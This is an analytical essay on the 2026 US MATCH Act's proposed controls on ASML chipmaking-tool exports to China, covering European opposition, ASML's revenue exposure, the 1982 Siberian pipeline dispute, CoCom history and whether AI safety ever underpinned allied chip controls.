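The Senate's version, drafted for the same defence bill, differs from the House text in ways that matter to the allies. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes the Senate version, and *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* (Amuse on X), a partisan newsletter article opposing the act, compares the two.

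| | House text | Senate amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | Once, up to 60 days | Once, up to 90 days |
| When American controls follow | Unless officials certify that every ally has matched | If an ally has not matched, diplomacy is exhausted and delay would materially harm national security |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence required | Licence required, with a policy of refusal |

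The Senate deadline, with its extension, is also 240 days, which may be why the deadline for allies is eight months in some accounts and five in others. The Senate text gives the administration more discretion, because officials could delay concluding that diplomacy had failed.

Both versions rest on rivalry with China. Baumgartner's reasons are the military uses of AI, China's transfer of civilian technology to its armed forces, and fair competition among toolmakers. The stated aims do not include preventing loss of control of an AI system. Maggie Goodlander, a Democratic congresswoman and sponsor, said that "America, not China, should lead the world in AI" (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, 2026).

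### The defence bill in early December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act 36 to 8 in April, according to Amuse on X. Its sponsors then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, Rocco reported in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that the senators managing the defence bill would include it along with two bills on AI chips. The House passed its own defence bill the same month, but the Senate's stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). Democrats voted against opening debate because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost, according to a news summary from Senator Banks's office (2026), so the delay had little to do with chips.

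Support for the MATCH Act grew in the autumn. On 12 November, three Republican committee chairmen in the House called for it to go into the final defence bill, and on 25 November a spokeswoman for Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, told Zhang that she expected the bill to include it. A scandal at Nvidia and a congressional hearing on 1 December about the company's chip controls brought more lawmakers behind the export bills. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* expected Congress to decide within weeks. As of early December, the MATCH Act had not become law.

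The administration seems less enthusiastic than Congress. It has not substantially tightened the equipment controls since taking office, as ChinaTalk observed in June. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, told European ministers that the bill came from Congress and agreed to keep talking, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US*. The White House has reportedly asked congressional staff to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

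### The Dutch case and its European support

The Dutch government mainly objects to the United States deciding what ASML can export. Its foreign ministry told POLITICO that "extraterritorial measures" are "unacceptable between partners". *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported the statement. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said more bluntly that the United States was "not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters.

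The Dutch government also dislikes blanket refusals. Sjoerdsma told parliament in June that his government shared its partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology but preferred to assess each licence application individually. The disagreement is narrower than the language about sovereignty suggests. Dutch officials already refuse some sales, and the dispute is over older machines, servicing and the right to make exceptions.

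Other European governments took the Dutch side when EU trade ministers met on 30 November. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which China's state news agency relays POLITICO's reporting, lists Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination with Washington on an equal footing, which does not suggest withdrawal.

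French trade minister Nicolas Forissier made the strongest statement, saying the EU would "have a response" if the bill affected European companies, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. He did not say what the response would be, and he wanted to wait for Congress to decide. Germany has a direct commercial interest because Zeiss supplies the mirrors and Trumpf the lasers for ASML's EUV machines. Zeiss warned that the measures would burden European companies disproportionately. Polish deputy minister Michał Baranowski was more cautious and urged both sides to cooperate on China policy and stop threatening each other.

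Europeans also rank their enemies differently. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026), argued that the bill needs allies who share a view of security, but that Europe's main security problem is Russia, towards which the American government appears accommodating. A government that doubts American help against Russia has less reason to accept losses in China to support American policy. But it also has less reason to provoke Washington while it still needs that help, so the argument is better evidence that allies will resent the controls than that they will defy them.

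The Dutch have kept talking to China as well. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen visited Beijing on 25 November and told reporters that his government was focused on stopping the MATCH Act. The two countries reaffirmed the importance of their regular talks on export controls and agreed to stay in touch about semiconductors. Their joint declaration did not mention the American bill, and Berendsen also complained during the visit about Chinese support for Russia's war in Ukraine. The talks look more like an attempt to limit retaliation than a move closer to China, since Chinese officials also control materials that European industry needs. Some in Washington will still see them as a move closer to China.

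### What ASML could lose

Published figures for ASML's dependence on China differ. Zhang gives 29.1 per cent of net sales in 2025, while IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 33 per cent of the year's revenue of €32.7 billion. The figures probably differ because ASML publishes two breakdowns. The one in its quarterly presentations covers sales of new machines, and the one in its annual report covers all sales, including service.

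The figure of 33 per cent is probably right for China's share of ASML's machine sales but too high for its share of the company's total sales. In 2025 ASML sold about €24.5 billion of machines and €8.2 billion of service and upgrades. A third of the machine sales is about €8.1 billion, and 29.1 per cent of the total is about €9.5 billion. The difference of €1.4 billion would be Chinese spending on service, close to the $1 billion to $1.5 billion that people usually cite.

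| Period | China's share of ASML's machine sales | China's share of all ASML's sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 15% | |
| 2024 | About 40% | More than a third |
| 2025 | 33% | 29.1% |
| First nine months of 2026 | | 19% |

ASML expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026. Because this share has fallen, the company has less to lose than two years earlier, though still several billion euros a year.

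A full servicing ban would cost ASML more than the lost service revenue. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that such a ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent, according to IO+. The lost revenue would equal about three-quarters of ASML's expected sales in China in 2026. The estimate makes sense if Chinese factories would stop buying scanners that nobody could repair.

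If Congress passed the bill, complying with it could also put ASML in breach of Chinese rules. In April, China issued regulations that let officials fine foreign companies, freeze their assets and restrict their trade if the companies carry out foreign laws that Beijing considers improperly extraterritorial. ASML had already warned in its annual report for 2025 of "conflicting regulations and legal liabilities".

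### Older scanners and Chinese AI chips

The bill's sponsors reply that the older scanners are used to make AI chips. A DUV immersion machine cannot print the finest lines in one exposure, but a factory can expose the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. SMIC uses this method to make Huawei's Ascend AI processors. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls DUV lithography the "most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain".

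The sponsors direct their commercial argument at Europeans too. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. Ricketts complains that American toolmakers are losing Chinese sales to allied competitors. Moolenaar's committee found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers raised their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. Because these totals include American suppliers, they are stronger evidence of a surge in Chinese buying than of allied companies backfilling lost American sales.

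Critics accept that Chinese factories make AI chips this way, but doubt that the bill would stop them. Hindustan Times reports an industry estimate that only about 40 per cent of the chips on such a wafer work, compared with the usual 80 per cent. It also quotes an analyst who thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits further with the tools they have. China already has at least 340 DUV machines, by one estimate. Memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough to expand for three years, so a ban on new sales would be slow to affect them.

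A servicing ban would work sooner. IO+ reports that yields at Chinese factories would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. But if ASML's engineers left, a Chinese lithography company could hire its local staff and take the machines apart to learn how they work. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's equipment market has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The ban would probably hurt Chinese AI chip production for some years and help Chinese toolmakers afterwards. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how long the harm would last, which a government would most want to know before giving up the sales.

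The bill would also affect chips that have little to do with AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it would need more DUV scanners to expand that production. This is a good argument for case-by-case licensing if officials can tell what a factory will actually make with its machines.

### Japan's quieter position

Japan has as much reason to object to the bill as the Netherlands does. The bill would cover Nikon's immersion scanners, and Tokyo Electron gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does. Japanese companies would also have to stop servicing machines in the listed factories. Yet the Japanese government is not known to have campaigned publicly against the bill as the Dutch have, and it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States in November.

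China is a nearer military threat to Japan than to any European country, and Japan has no equivalent of the EU to share the cost of a trade dispute with Washington. Japanese officials may be objecting privately, but the public opposition is European. A Dutch refusal would have less effect if Japan complied, because Chinese chip factories need Japanese coating, cleaning and deposition tools as well as Dutch scanners.

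### Nvidia's sales and the charge of a double standard

European politicians point out that Washington wants to stop ASML selling older machines to China while allowing Nvidia to sell AI processors there. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said the contrast "doesn't make any sense". In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain weaker AI chips sold in China. That December Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200, with the government taking a 25 per cent share, but the best American chips remained off limits.

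American officials can partly defend selling processors to China while restricting scanners, the machines that print chips. A scanner can print chips for decades, whereas a processor does a fixed amount of work and becomes obsolete within a few years, and Washington can block the sale of replacements. Chinese companies that buy from Nvidia also have less reason to buy Huawei's chips, which would help fund the factories that make them.

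The revenue share is harder to defend. If an H200 in a Chinese data centre endangers American security, giving the US government a quarter of the price does not make it less dangerous. A Dutch minister who has to tell ASML's employees that security requires them to lose business can reasonably ask why an American company may sell to China if it pays its government a share. The sales would also seem odd to anyone worried about dangerous AI models, because the chips give Chinese developers computing power immediately, while a scanner does so only after a chipmaker has spent years learning to use it.

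Some members of Congress are more consistent than the White House. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of highly advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwells, to China for 18 months, according to the summary from Senator Banks's office. It is one of two chip bills that senators wanted to pair with the MATCH Act. If Congress passed both acts, the charge of a double standard would be somewhat weaker, but the Dutch objection to American jurisdiction would remain.

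### The restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026

American export controls have also affected Europeans as customers. In June 2026, the US government required a licence for foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which cut off users abroad for a few weeks.

A factory that loses its supplier can keep using the scanner it owns, at least for a while, but a company using Claude can lose access the same day because each request goes to servers that Anthropic controls or rents. A German manufacturer that had built one of the new models into its software would have had to switch to an older or weaker one with almost no warning.

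The restriction strengthened the argument for European data centres and models, but its effect on European policy on chip controls is less clear. A government that fears losing access to American AI has a long-term reason to reduce its dependence and a short-term reason not to annoy Washington. The EU joined Pax Silica while the restriction was still in force, so the short-term reason seems to have been at least as strong in June.

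### AI safety in the European objections

The reported objections from the Dutch, French and German sides concern sovereignty, lost sales, Chinese retaliation and American inconsistency. AI safety plays almost no part in them. The Netherlands signed the Paris Declaration, which warns of loss of control, on 9 November 2026. Nine days later, news outlets reported that it had called the MATCH Act unacceptable, in a statement that did not refer to loss of control.

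An indirect effect is still plausible. If the United States had justified its controls by the dangers of advanced AI, and had limited its own developers too, Dutch ministers could have told voters that everyone was making a sacrifice for the same reason. That argument is much harder to make when the American justification is "America, not China, should lead the world in AI." But the Dutch resisted copying American controls in 2022, before the safety institutes existed, for much the same reasons as they give now.

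Fear of dangerous AI would, if anything, be a reason to support the bill. Fewer DUV scanners in China would mean less computing power there, and an ally mainly concerned about China's computing power would want to keep its own controls and restrict American chip sales as well. A safety-minded government might oppose American control over ASML to protect its sovereignty, but it would need another reason to sell the machines to China.

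### The EU's Blocking Statute

The EU could answer the MATCH Act with the Blocking Statute, a 1996 regulation against foreign laws that extend to European companies. The EU adopted it after Congress penalised foreign companies for trading with Cuba, Iran and Libya. An annex lists the foreign laws it covers, and the European Commission can propose additions, subject to objection by the member states or the European Parliament.

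Once a law is in the annex, European companies are forbidden to comply with it and must tell the Commission if it affects their interests. Courts in the EU cannot enforce foreign judgments based on the law, and companies can sue to recover losses it causes them. National governments set the penalties for obeying it. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its own interests or those of the EU.

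The statute has a poor record. In 2018 the EU extended it to the American sanctions on Iran that Trump was reimposing, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more than Iran's. Companies can often say they stopped trading for commercial reasons. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company that ends a contract may have to prove it was not obeying the listed sanctions. The ruling made this excuse riskier but did not bring much trade back.

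The EU's blocking statute would be awkward to use in ASML's case. If the EU added the MATCH Act to the statute's annex, ASML would face European penalties for obeying American law and American penalties for breaking it. ASML makes light sources in San Diego and sells machines to American chipmakers, so it could not simply leave the United States the way some companies left Iran. The Dutch government could keep granting licences for China, but neither it nor the statute could make American suppliers provide the parts. Adding the bill might still give the EU something to trade away in negotiations, which is probably its best use.

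The EU also has an instrument against economic coercion, in force since 2023, that lets it restrict trade, investment and public contracts when a foreign government uses economic pressure to change European policy. Using it against the United States would impose costs on American companies rather than on ASML. Member states would have to agree by a qualified majority that coercion had occurred, and Washington could retaliate.

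### The Siberian pipeline dispute of 1982

Allied governments have defied American export controls before. In the early 1980s, Western European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to West Germany, France, Italy and other customers. The pumping stations needed turbines, many of which used rotors or designs from the American company General Electric.

After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies making equipment under American licences. The extended ban applied to contracts that European companies had already signed.

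Margaret Thatcher's government, though close to Reagan, used a 1980 law to forbid several companies from complying with the American controls. The French government ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver compressors for the pipeline. West Germany and Italy also supported their exporters. In September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, an American-owned Dutch company, to deliver geophones (instruments that detect ground vibrations) bound for the Soviet Union. The court found no basis in international law for the American claim to jurisdiction. Washington punished several of the exporters by denying them American goods and technology.

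Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. They could delay the pipeline but probably not stop it, and they had started a dispute with Britain, France, West Germany and Italy. They also looked inconsistent, because that summer Reagan had extended an agreement to sell American grain to the Soviet Union. His new secretary of state, George Shultz, gave him a reason to lift them by negotiating an understanding with the allies to tighten controls on strategic technology and avoid new gas contracts while they studied the question. The French government denied that it had agreed to any bargain. The pipeline was delivering gas to Western Europe by 1984.

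The 1982 dispute strongly resembles the one in 2026. In both, the United States claimed jurisdiction over foreign goods, European governments protested together, and Americans made profitable sales to the rival the controls targeted. The allies resisted in 1982 even though they depended on American troops during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, so military dependence alone does not make governments obey.

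But the pipeline companies needed only to finish particular contracts, and some had already received the American rotors. Once the goods had shipped, Washington could punish the exporter but could not undo the sale. ASML, by contrast, needs American parts for every scanner it will build, and its Chinese customers need years of servicing. A sustained American cut-off could also stop ASML supplying TSMC, Samsung and Intel. That would hurt the United States badly and might make Washington hesitate, but the Dutch government would be risking far more than ASML's sales to China.

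European governments also wanted the Soviet gas, while the Netherlands does not need SMIC to make better chips and agrees that China should not have the most advanced machines. Reagan could lift his own order, but if Congress passed the MATCH Act, Trump could avoid enforcing it only by using whatever discretion it left him or by ignoring it. According to Amuse on X, Sjoerdsma has said that the Netherlands would ask the administration not to enforce the law, which suggests that his government would try persuasion before defiance.

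The pipeline dispute did not break up the Western system of export controls either. The allies remained in CoCom, the committee that coordinated their restrictions on the Soviet bloc, and tightened its lists in the following years. They had refused to let Washington override their contracts, but they still considered the Soviet Union a threat and continued to withhold military technology from it.

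## Whether AI safety ever held the chip coalition together

CoCom's members quarrelled over a gas pipeline, but they agreed that Western technology should not strengthen the Soviet armed forces. The governments behind the chip controls have also had to say why they restrict exports. In 2025 Washington stopped talking about the danger of catastrophic AI, which may have weakened the joint effort if fear of that danger was one of their reasons. Otherwise, the change of language cannot have had that effect, and the dispute over ASML must have other causes.

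### AI in the American rules of 2022 and 2024

When the United States introduced its chip controls in October 2022, officials described AI as a tool of the Chinese armed forces and police. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions faster and more accurate, and to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and jamming. The bureau said China was also using supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and AI surveillance to track its citizens without regard for their rights.

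The Bureau described AI as dangerous because it works well for its owner. It did not cite the risk of models acting in ways their developers never intended. Three weeks before the rule came out, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had also made an argument about rivalry, saying that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

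The Bureau used China's policy of "military-civil fusion" to justify the breadth of the rule. Older controls on Americans' work abroad generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to a forbidden use, such as a missile programme. The Bureau argued that China deliberately removes barriers between civilian and military research, so a supplier often cannot tell what its goods are for. It therefore required licences for supporting advanced chip production in China even when nobody knew the final use. This argument depends on facts about China and would not justify withholding chips from a laboratory in France or California.

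By December 2024, when the Biden administration restricted high-bandwidth memory, it had signed the Bletchley text and founded a safety institute, but its reasons for restricting chips had hardly changed. Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) said the December measures covered chips that could enable AI applications "of national security concern", and called the memory critical to training and running AI at scale. It also said the controls up to then rested on a judgement that military and intelligence services in certain countries could benefit from even a small number of advanced chips. That judgement fits poorly with a fear of catastrophic AI. A developer may need tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model, so a government worried mainly about such models could have let small orders through.

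### Dutch and Japanese reasons

In a March 2023 letter published by the Tweede Kamer, Dutch trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher gave parliament three goals for controlling chip technology, none of which concerned what an AI model might do by itself. The government wanted to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses, such as military operations and weapons of mass destruction, to avoid unwelcome long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Officials were to weigh every licence application against all three goals.

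Schreinemacher's order of June 2023, published in the Staatscourant, gives a longer explanation. She wrote that advanced chips can contribute crucially to modern weapons, so uncontrolled exports of chipmaking machines affect public security, including international peace and stability. She added that such exports could have "other, significant implications" for Dutch and allied security in the long term, without specifying them. These could include AI risk, but the annex does not mention AI, and the strategic dependence she had described to parliament three months earlier fits better.

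European law left the minister room to mention AI. The EU regulation on dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) lets a member state add its own controls only for reasons of public security or human rights. Public security expressly includes preventing terrorism, so she could have cited the danger of an AI model helping terrorists make a pathogen.

Timing is a better excuse, since in the spring of 2023 few governments had a policy on frontier AI and the Bletchley summit was still months away. The later Dutch measures are therefore a fairer test. In September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit, the Dutch government extended its controls to scanners that align layers to within 2.4 nanometres. It expected nine licence applications at first and five a year afterwards. Its reason, given in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp*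 (2024), was that these machines, too, could help make chips for advanced military use.

In January 2025, the Dutch government added more equipment for deposition, cleaning and inspection to its export controls in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025). It again cited military use and public security. The measure took effect on 1 April, seven weeks after Vance's speech in Paris. That May, four Dutch ministers and a state secretary described the chip industry to parliament in the Eerste Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Economische Zaken* (2025). They listed AI as one use of chips, between communications and food production.

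In March 2023, Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, gave similar reasons for the Japanese controls, saying Japan wanted to prevent military use of its technology and to meet its responsibility for international peace. The second phrase resembles language in the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, under which Japan licenses sensitive exports. He is not known to have mentioned dangers from AI itself.

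| Measure | Main reasons given | AI danger independent of China |
|---|---|---|
| US rule, October 2022 | Chinese military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction, surveillance | No |
| Dutch letter, March 2023 | Military use, strategic dependence, technological leadership | No |
| Dutch order, June 2023 | Advanced weapons, weapons of mass destruction, public security | No |
| Japanese rules, 2023 | Military use, international peace and security | None known |
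| Dutch extension, September 2024 | Advanced military use, public security | No |
| US controls, December 2024 | AI applications of national security concern | Not in the Bureau's later summary |
| US AI Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Diversion to countries of concern, misuse, American leadership | Yes |
| Dutch extension, in force April 2025 | Military use, public security | No |

Computable, a Dutch trade publication, described the licence requirement as aimed mainly at China in practice and as following American policy. If that is right, the Dutch government's unstated reasons were China and American pressure, neither of which has much to do with AI safety.

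### The AI Diffusion rule

The one clear exception came on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, when the Bureau issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion rule. It required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted buyers. It also introduced the first controls on model weights, the numbers set during a model's training. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's permission. The Bureau exempted openly published weights. Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May.

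The Bureau of Industry and Security described a much broader range of dangers than it had in 2022. It warned that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and could support powerful cyberattacks. It was worried about non-state actors as well as governments. It also quoted Biden's national security memorandum on AI, which said that "harmful outcomes could occur even without malicious intent" if systems lacked sufficient protections. The Bureau said that spreading advanced AI in stages would, among other benefits, allow time to study each generation of models and develop "safety mitigations" before the weights and the largest groups of chips spread around the world.

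Giving safety researchers more time was a minor reason for the rule, though it would hold even if China did not exist. The Bureau mainly worried that chips or weights sent to any country, even an ally, could end up in a hostile one through theft or resale. It also wanted to keep the United States ahead in AI. The rule would have given time for safety work only abroad, because American developers could still train models of any size at home, and nobody had to use the delay to make models safer.

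The Bureau sorted the rest of the world into three groups:

- Eighteen favoured places could generally buy chips without a licence, after certifying that they would follow certain conditions. One was not to rent foreign companies from outside the group enough computing power to train a controlled model.
- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, together with Macau, remained under the existing strict controls.
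- Everyone else could buy small quantities freely and larger ones up to a national limit for 2025 to 2027. Data centres could exceed it if they accepted strict security measures. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts this group at about 120 countries.

Officials ranked countries by whether their governments prevented the diversion of advanced technology and whether their companies would use AI in ways that served shared security interests. They did not ask how a country regulated AI. Singapore and Kenya faced limits even though they belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, while Taiwan faced none even though it had been left out of the Bletchley summit. The favoured group included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose companies are essential to the chip supply chain, but only ten of the EU's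 27 members.

Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* interprets the framework as using American and allied dominance in chips to bring AI developers into a closely monitored system. The framework is the closest any government has come to Belfield's idea of supplying chips only to countries that accept oversight. Belfield's inspectors would have checked whether a country regulated dangerous training, whereas the Bureau mostly looked at the risk of chip theft.

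European officials objected to the ranking. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the EU commissioners for technology and trade, said they were concerned about restrictions on some member states and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security threat. Poland, a close military ally on Russia's border, objected to being in the restricted group. A German company could buy chips freely for a data centre in Munich but not for one in Warsaw. The reported complaints were about access and status, and European officials did not publicly dispute the Bureau's account of AI risk.

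The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of it was to apply. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The Bureau complained that the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Poland's reaction supported the complaint about foreign relations.

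The rescission removed the worldwide licence requirement, the national limits and the controls on weights before companies had to comply with most of them. It also removed the only American chip rule that was justified by AI safety independently of China. But it left the earlier controls on China in place and did not affect the machines that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to restrict. No ally is known to have adopted a similar rule. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the "key allies" that the White House wanted to enlist in its own plan that July were probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Biden's officials had courted the same three countries.

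The restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026, which also covered foreigners living in the United States, is a partial second exception. Woodward and Rogoyski link it to concern about cyberattacks, because Anthropic had reported that a preview model could find critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. The restriction responded to what a model could do and was not aimed only at China, but allied governments had no part in it, and some lost access.

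### Why countries join sanctions and stay in them

Research on sanctions suggests what, other than AI safety, might have held the chip coalition together. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin asked how one government persuades others to join its sanctions. She used game theory to predict when they would agree, tested the predictions on about a hundred cases since 1945, and then examined several in detail.

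Martin found that countries cooperated more when the leading country accepted high costs itself. Other governments worry that the leader will lose interest, or that its companies will quietly keep trading while their own companies obey. They find a leader more believable when it has visibly given up sales. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, for example, the United States stopped asking CoCom to approve exceptions for its own exporters, who had used them most. The allies largely accepted the same restraint.

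She also found more cooperation when an international institution supported the sanctions. During the 1982 Falklands War, most members of the European Community had little interest in the islands but joined Britain's sanctions against Argentina. Martin argues that the Community helped because its members constantly bargained over other matters, such as farm prices and the budget, which Britain could link to the sanctions.

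Daniel Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000) examines what happens after countries join a sanctions coalition. Earlier statistics seemed to show that sanctions worked less well when more countries cooperated. One possible explanation was that coalitions bargain badly with the target because their members want different things. Another was that members agree at first and then slip back into trading as their companies find opportunities. Drezner tested both on a large set of twentieth-century sanctions, and the evidence favoured the second. Coalitions backed by an international organisation held up better, while informal ones tended to erode.

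Most of these sanctions were meant to change a government's behaviour, whereas chip controls are meant to deny China a capability. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) is a closer comparison because it had the same purpose as the chip controls. It began work in Paris in 1950 with the United States and its main European allies, and Japan joined in 1952. Members kept common lists of military, nuclear and industrial goods that they would not sell to communist countries, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. CoCom had no treaty, and each government enforced the lists under its own law.

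According to Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), the United States wanted to weaken the whole Soviet economy in the early 1950s, while its European allies wanted to withhold only goods of clear military value. Congress passed a law in 1951 that threatened to end aid to countries selling forbidden goods, but successive presidents avoided carrying out the threat. By 1954 the allies had insisted on much shorter lists of forbidden goods. Mastanduno concluded that the narrower embargo lasted because its members shared the military reason for it. He also thought it depended on American restraint and weakened in the 1970s when Washington sought many exceptions for its own companies.

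The allies disagreed over China then too. After Chinese troops entered the Korean War, CoCom's members applied a stricter list to China than to the Soviet Union. Britain, which wanted the trade, abandoned the extra restrictions in 1957, and most other members soon did the same. The United States kept its own embargo for more than a decade longer. The allies that dropped the extra restrictions stayed in CoCom and kept the ordinary controls.

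CoCom is probably the best historical example of an export-control coalition losing its shared reason for existing. It closed in March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its members replaced it with the much weaker Wassenaar Arrangement, which gives no member a veto over another's sales.

### What the theories predict for 2025 and 2026

The findings of Martin, Drezner and Mastanduno suggest how a coalition will respond when its leader changes its justification but keeps the policy, although none of them studied that case. On Mastanduno's account, a coalition should survive as long as its members share the reason they actually rely on. For chips, that reason was military. In 2025 the White House kept it and dropped AI safety, a justification the Dutch and Japanese had never used, so their controls should have stayed in place. Allies should resist when Washington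 extends the controls beyond what they consider militarily important.

The controls stayed in place, and in Europe they spread. In March 2023 Schreinemacher had doubted that other EU countries would copy the Dutch list, since few of them made such machines. On 8 September 2025, seven months after the Paris summit, the European Commission adopted a regulation that made much of the list binding across the EU from 15 November. The Dutch government then removed the items the regulation covered from its national list, as Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) explains. These included the newer immersion scanners and pellicles, the thin films that protect photomasks in EUV machines. The Netherlands kept its own control on the older immersion scanners.

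The regulation probably stopped few additional sales. Only two of the products were new to Dutch controls, and the Dutch government knew of no company in the country that made or exported them. Still, a coalition that had just lost something important would be unlikely to extend its rules from one EU member to all 27. Dutch ministers did not protest loudly until Congress proposed controls on every immersion scanner and on the servicing of machines already in China. The British made a similar choice in 1957, when they rejected stricter rules for China but kept the common ones.

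Martin's work suggests a different weakness. American toolmakers lost Chinese sales before their Dutch and Japanese competitors did, which made the American request in 2022 more credible. In 2025 Washington began allowing some of Nvidia's sales to China and taking a share of the revenue. A leader that earns money from exceptions should find it harder to ask others for sacrifices, and European politicians have made this complaint. The allies also have no chip committee like CoCom where they could settle such disputes. The EU list gives the European members their own institution, but the United States, Japan and South Korea are outside it.

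Drezner would expect an informal coalition to erode regardless of what its leader says about AI. The surge in equipment sales to Chinese state-owned companies between 2022 and 2024 is weak evidence of cheating, since many of the sales were legal. But the surge happened while US officials still spoke of catastrophic risk. If safety language had restrained anyone, its effect should have been visible in those years.

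Tariffs, the war in Ukraine and changes of government also affected relations between the allies after 2024, and nobody can know what the allies would have done if Washington had kept using the language of AI safety. But the sanctions research and the official record both suggest that the allies' shared reason for restricting chips is that they could help the Chinese armed forces. For a government with that concern, an American decision to sell China the H200 is more troubling than the absence of "safety" from a White House plan, because the sale suggests that Washington is willing to bargain over the military danger.

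### Reasons outside the official texts

Official justifications leave out some of what makes a policy possible. Lawyers write them to survive a court challenge, while ministers may use other arguments to persuade colleagues, voters or a foreign government. A Dutch member of parliament who knew little about chips might have accepted lost exports more easily if the United States also seemed serious about dangerous AI. No government published a record of the private talks of January 2023, so they could have included such arguments.

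Governments had little need for this kind of persuasion, however. Schreinemacher introduced the Dutch controls by ministerial order and only had to inform parliament. Japan's trade ministry changed its own regulations after a public consultation. The American rule of 2022 began to take effect before the public had commented on it. No legislature had to vote on the measures, so concern about AI safety could not have won them a majority. Schreinemacher also did not mention AI safety in the letter to parliament, where a minister would naturally use whatever arguments were likely to persuade.

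The better reply is that governments would have to argue that AI itself is dangerous to justify some controls that do not exist yet. Military rivalry with China gives a Dutch minister no reason to refuse a lithography scanner to a factory in Arizona, and a Korean minister no reason to limit memory chips for a data centre in Texas. The Biden administration had already found its case against China insufficient when it wanted to restrict sales to countries such as Poland and Singapore, so it added arguments about terrorists, accidents and time for safety work.

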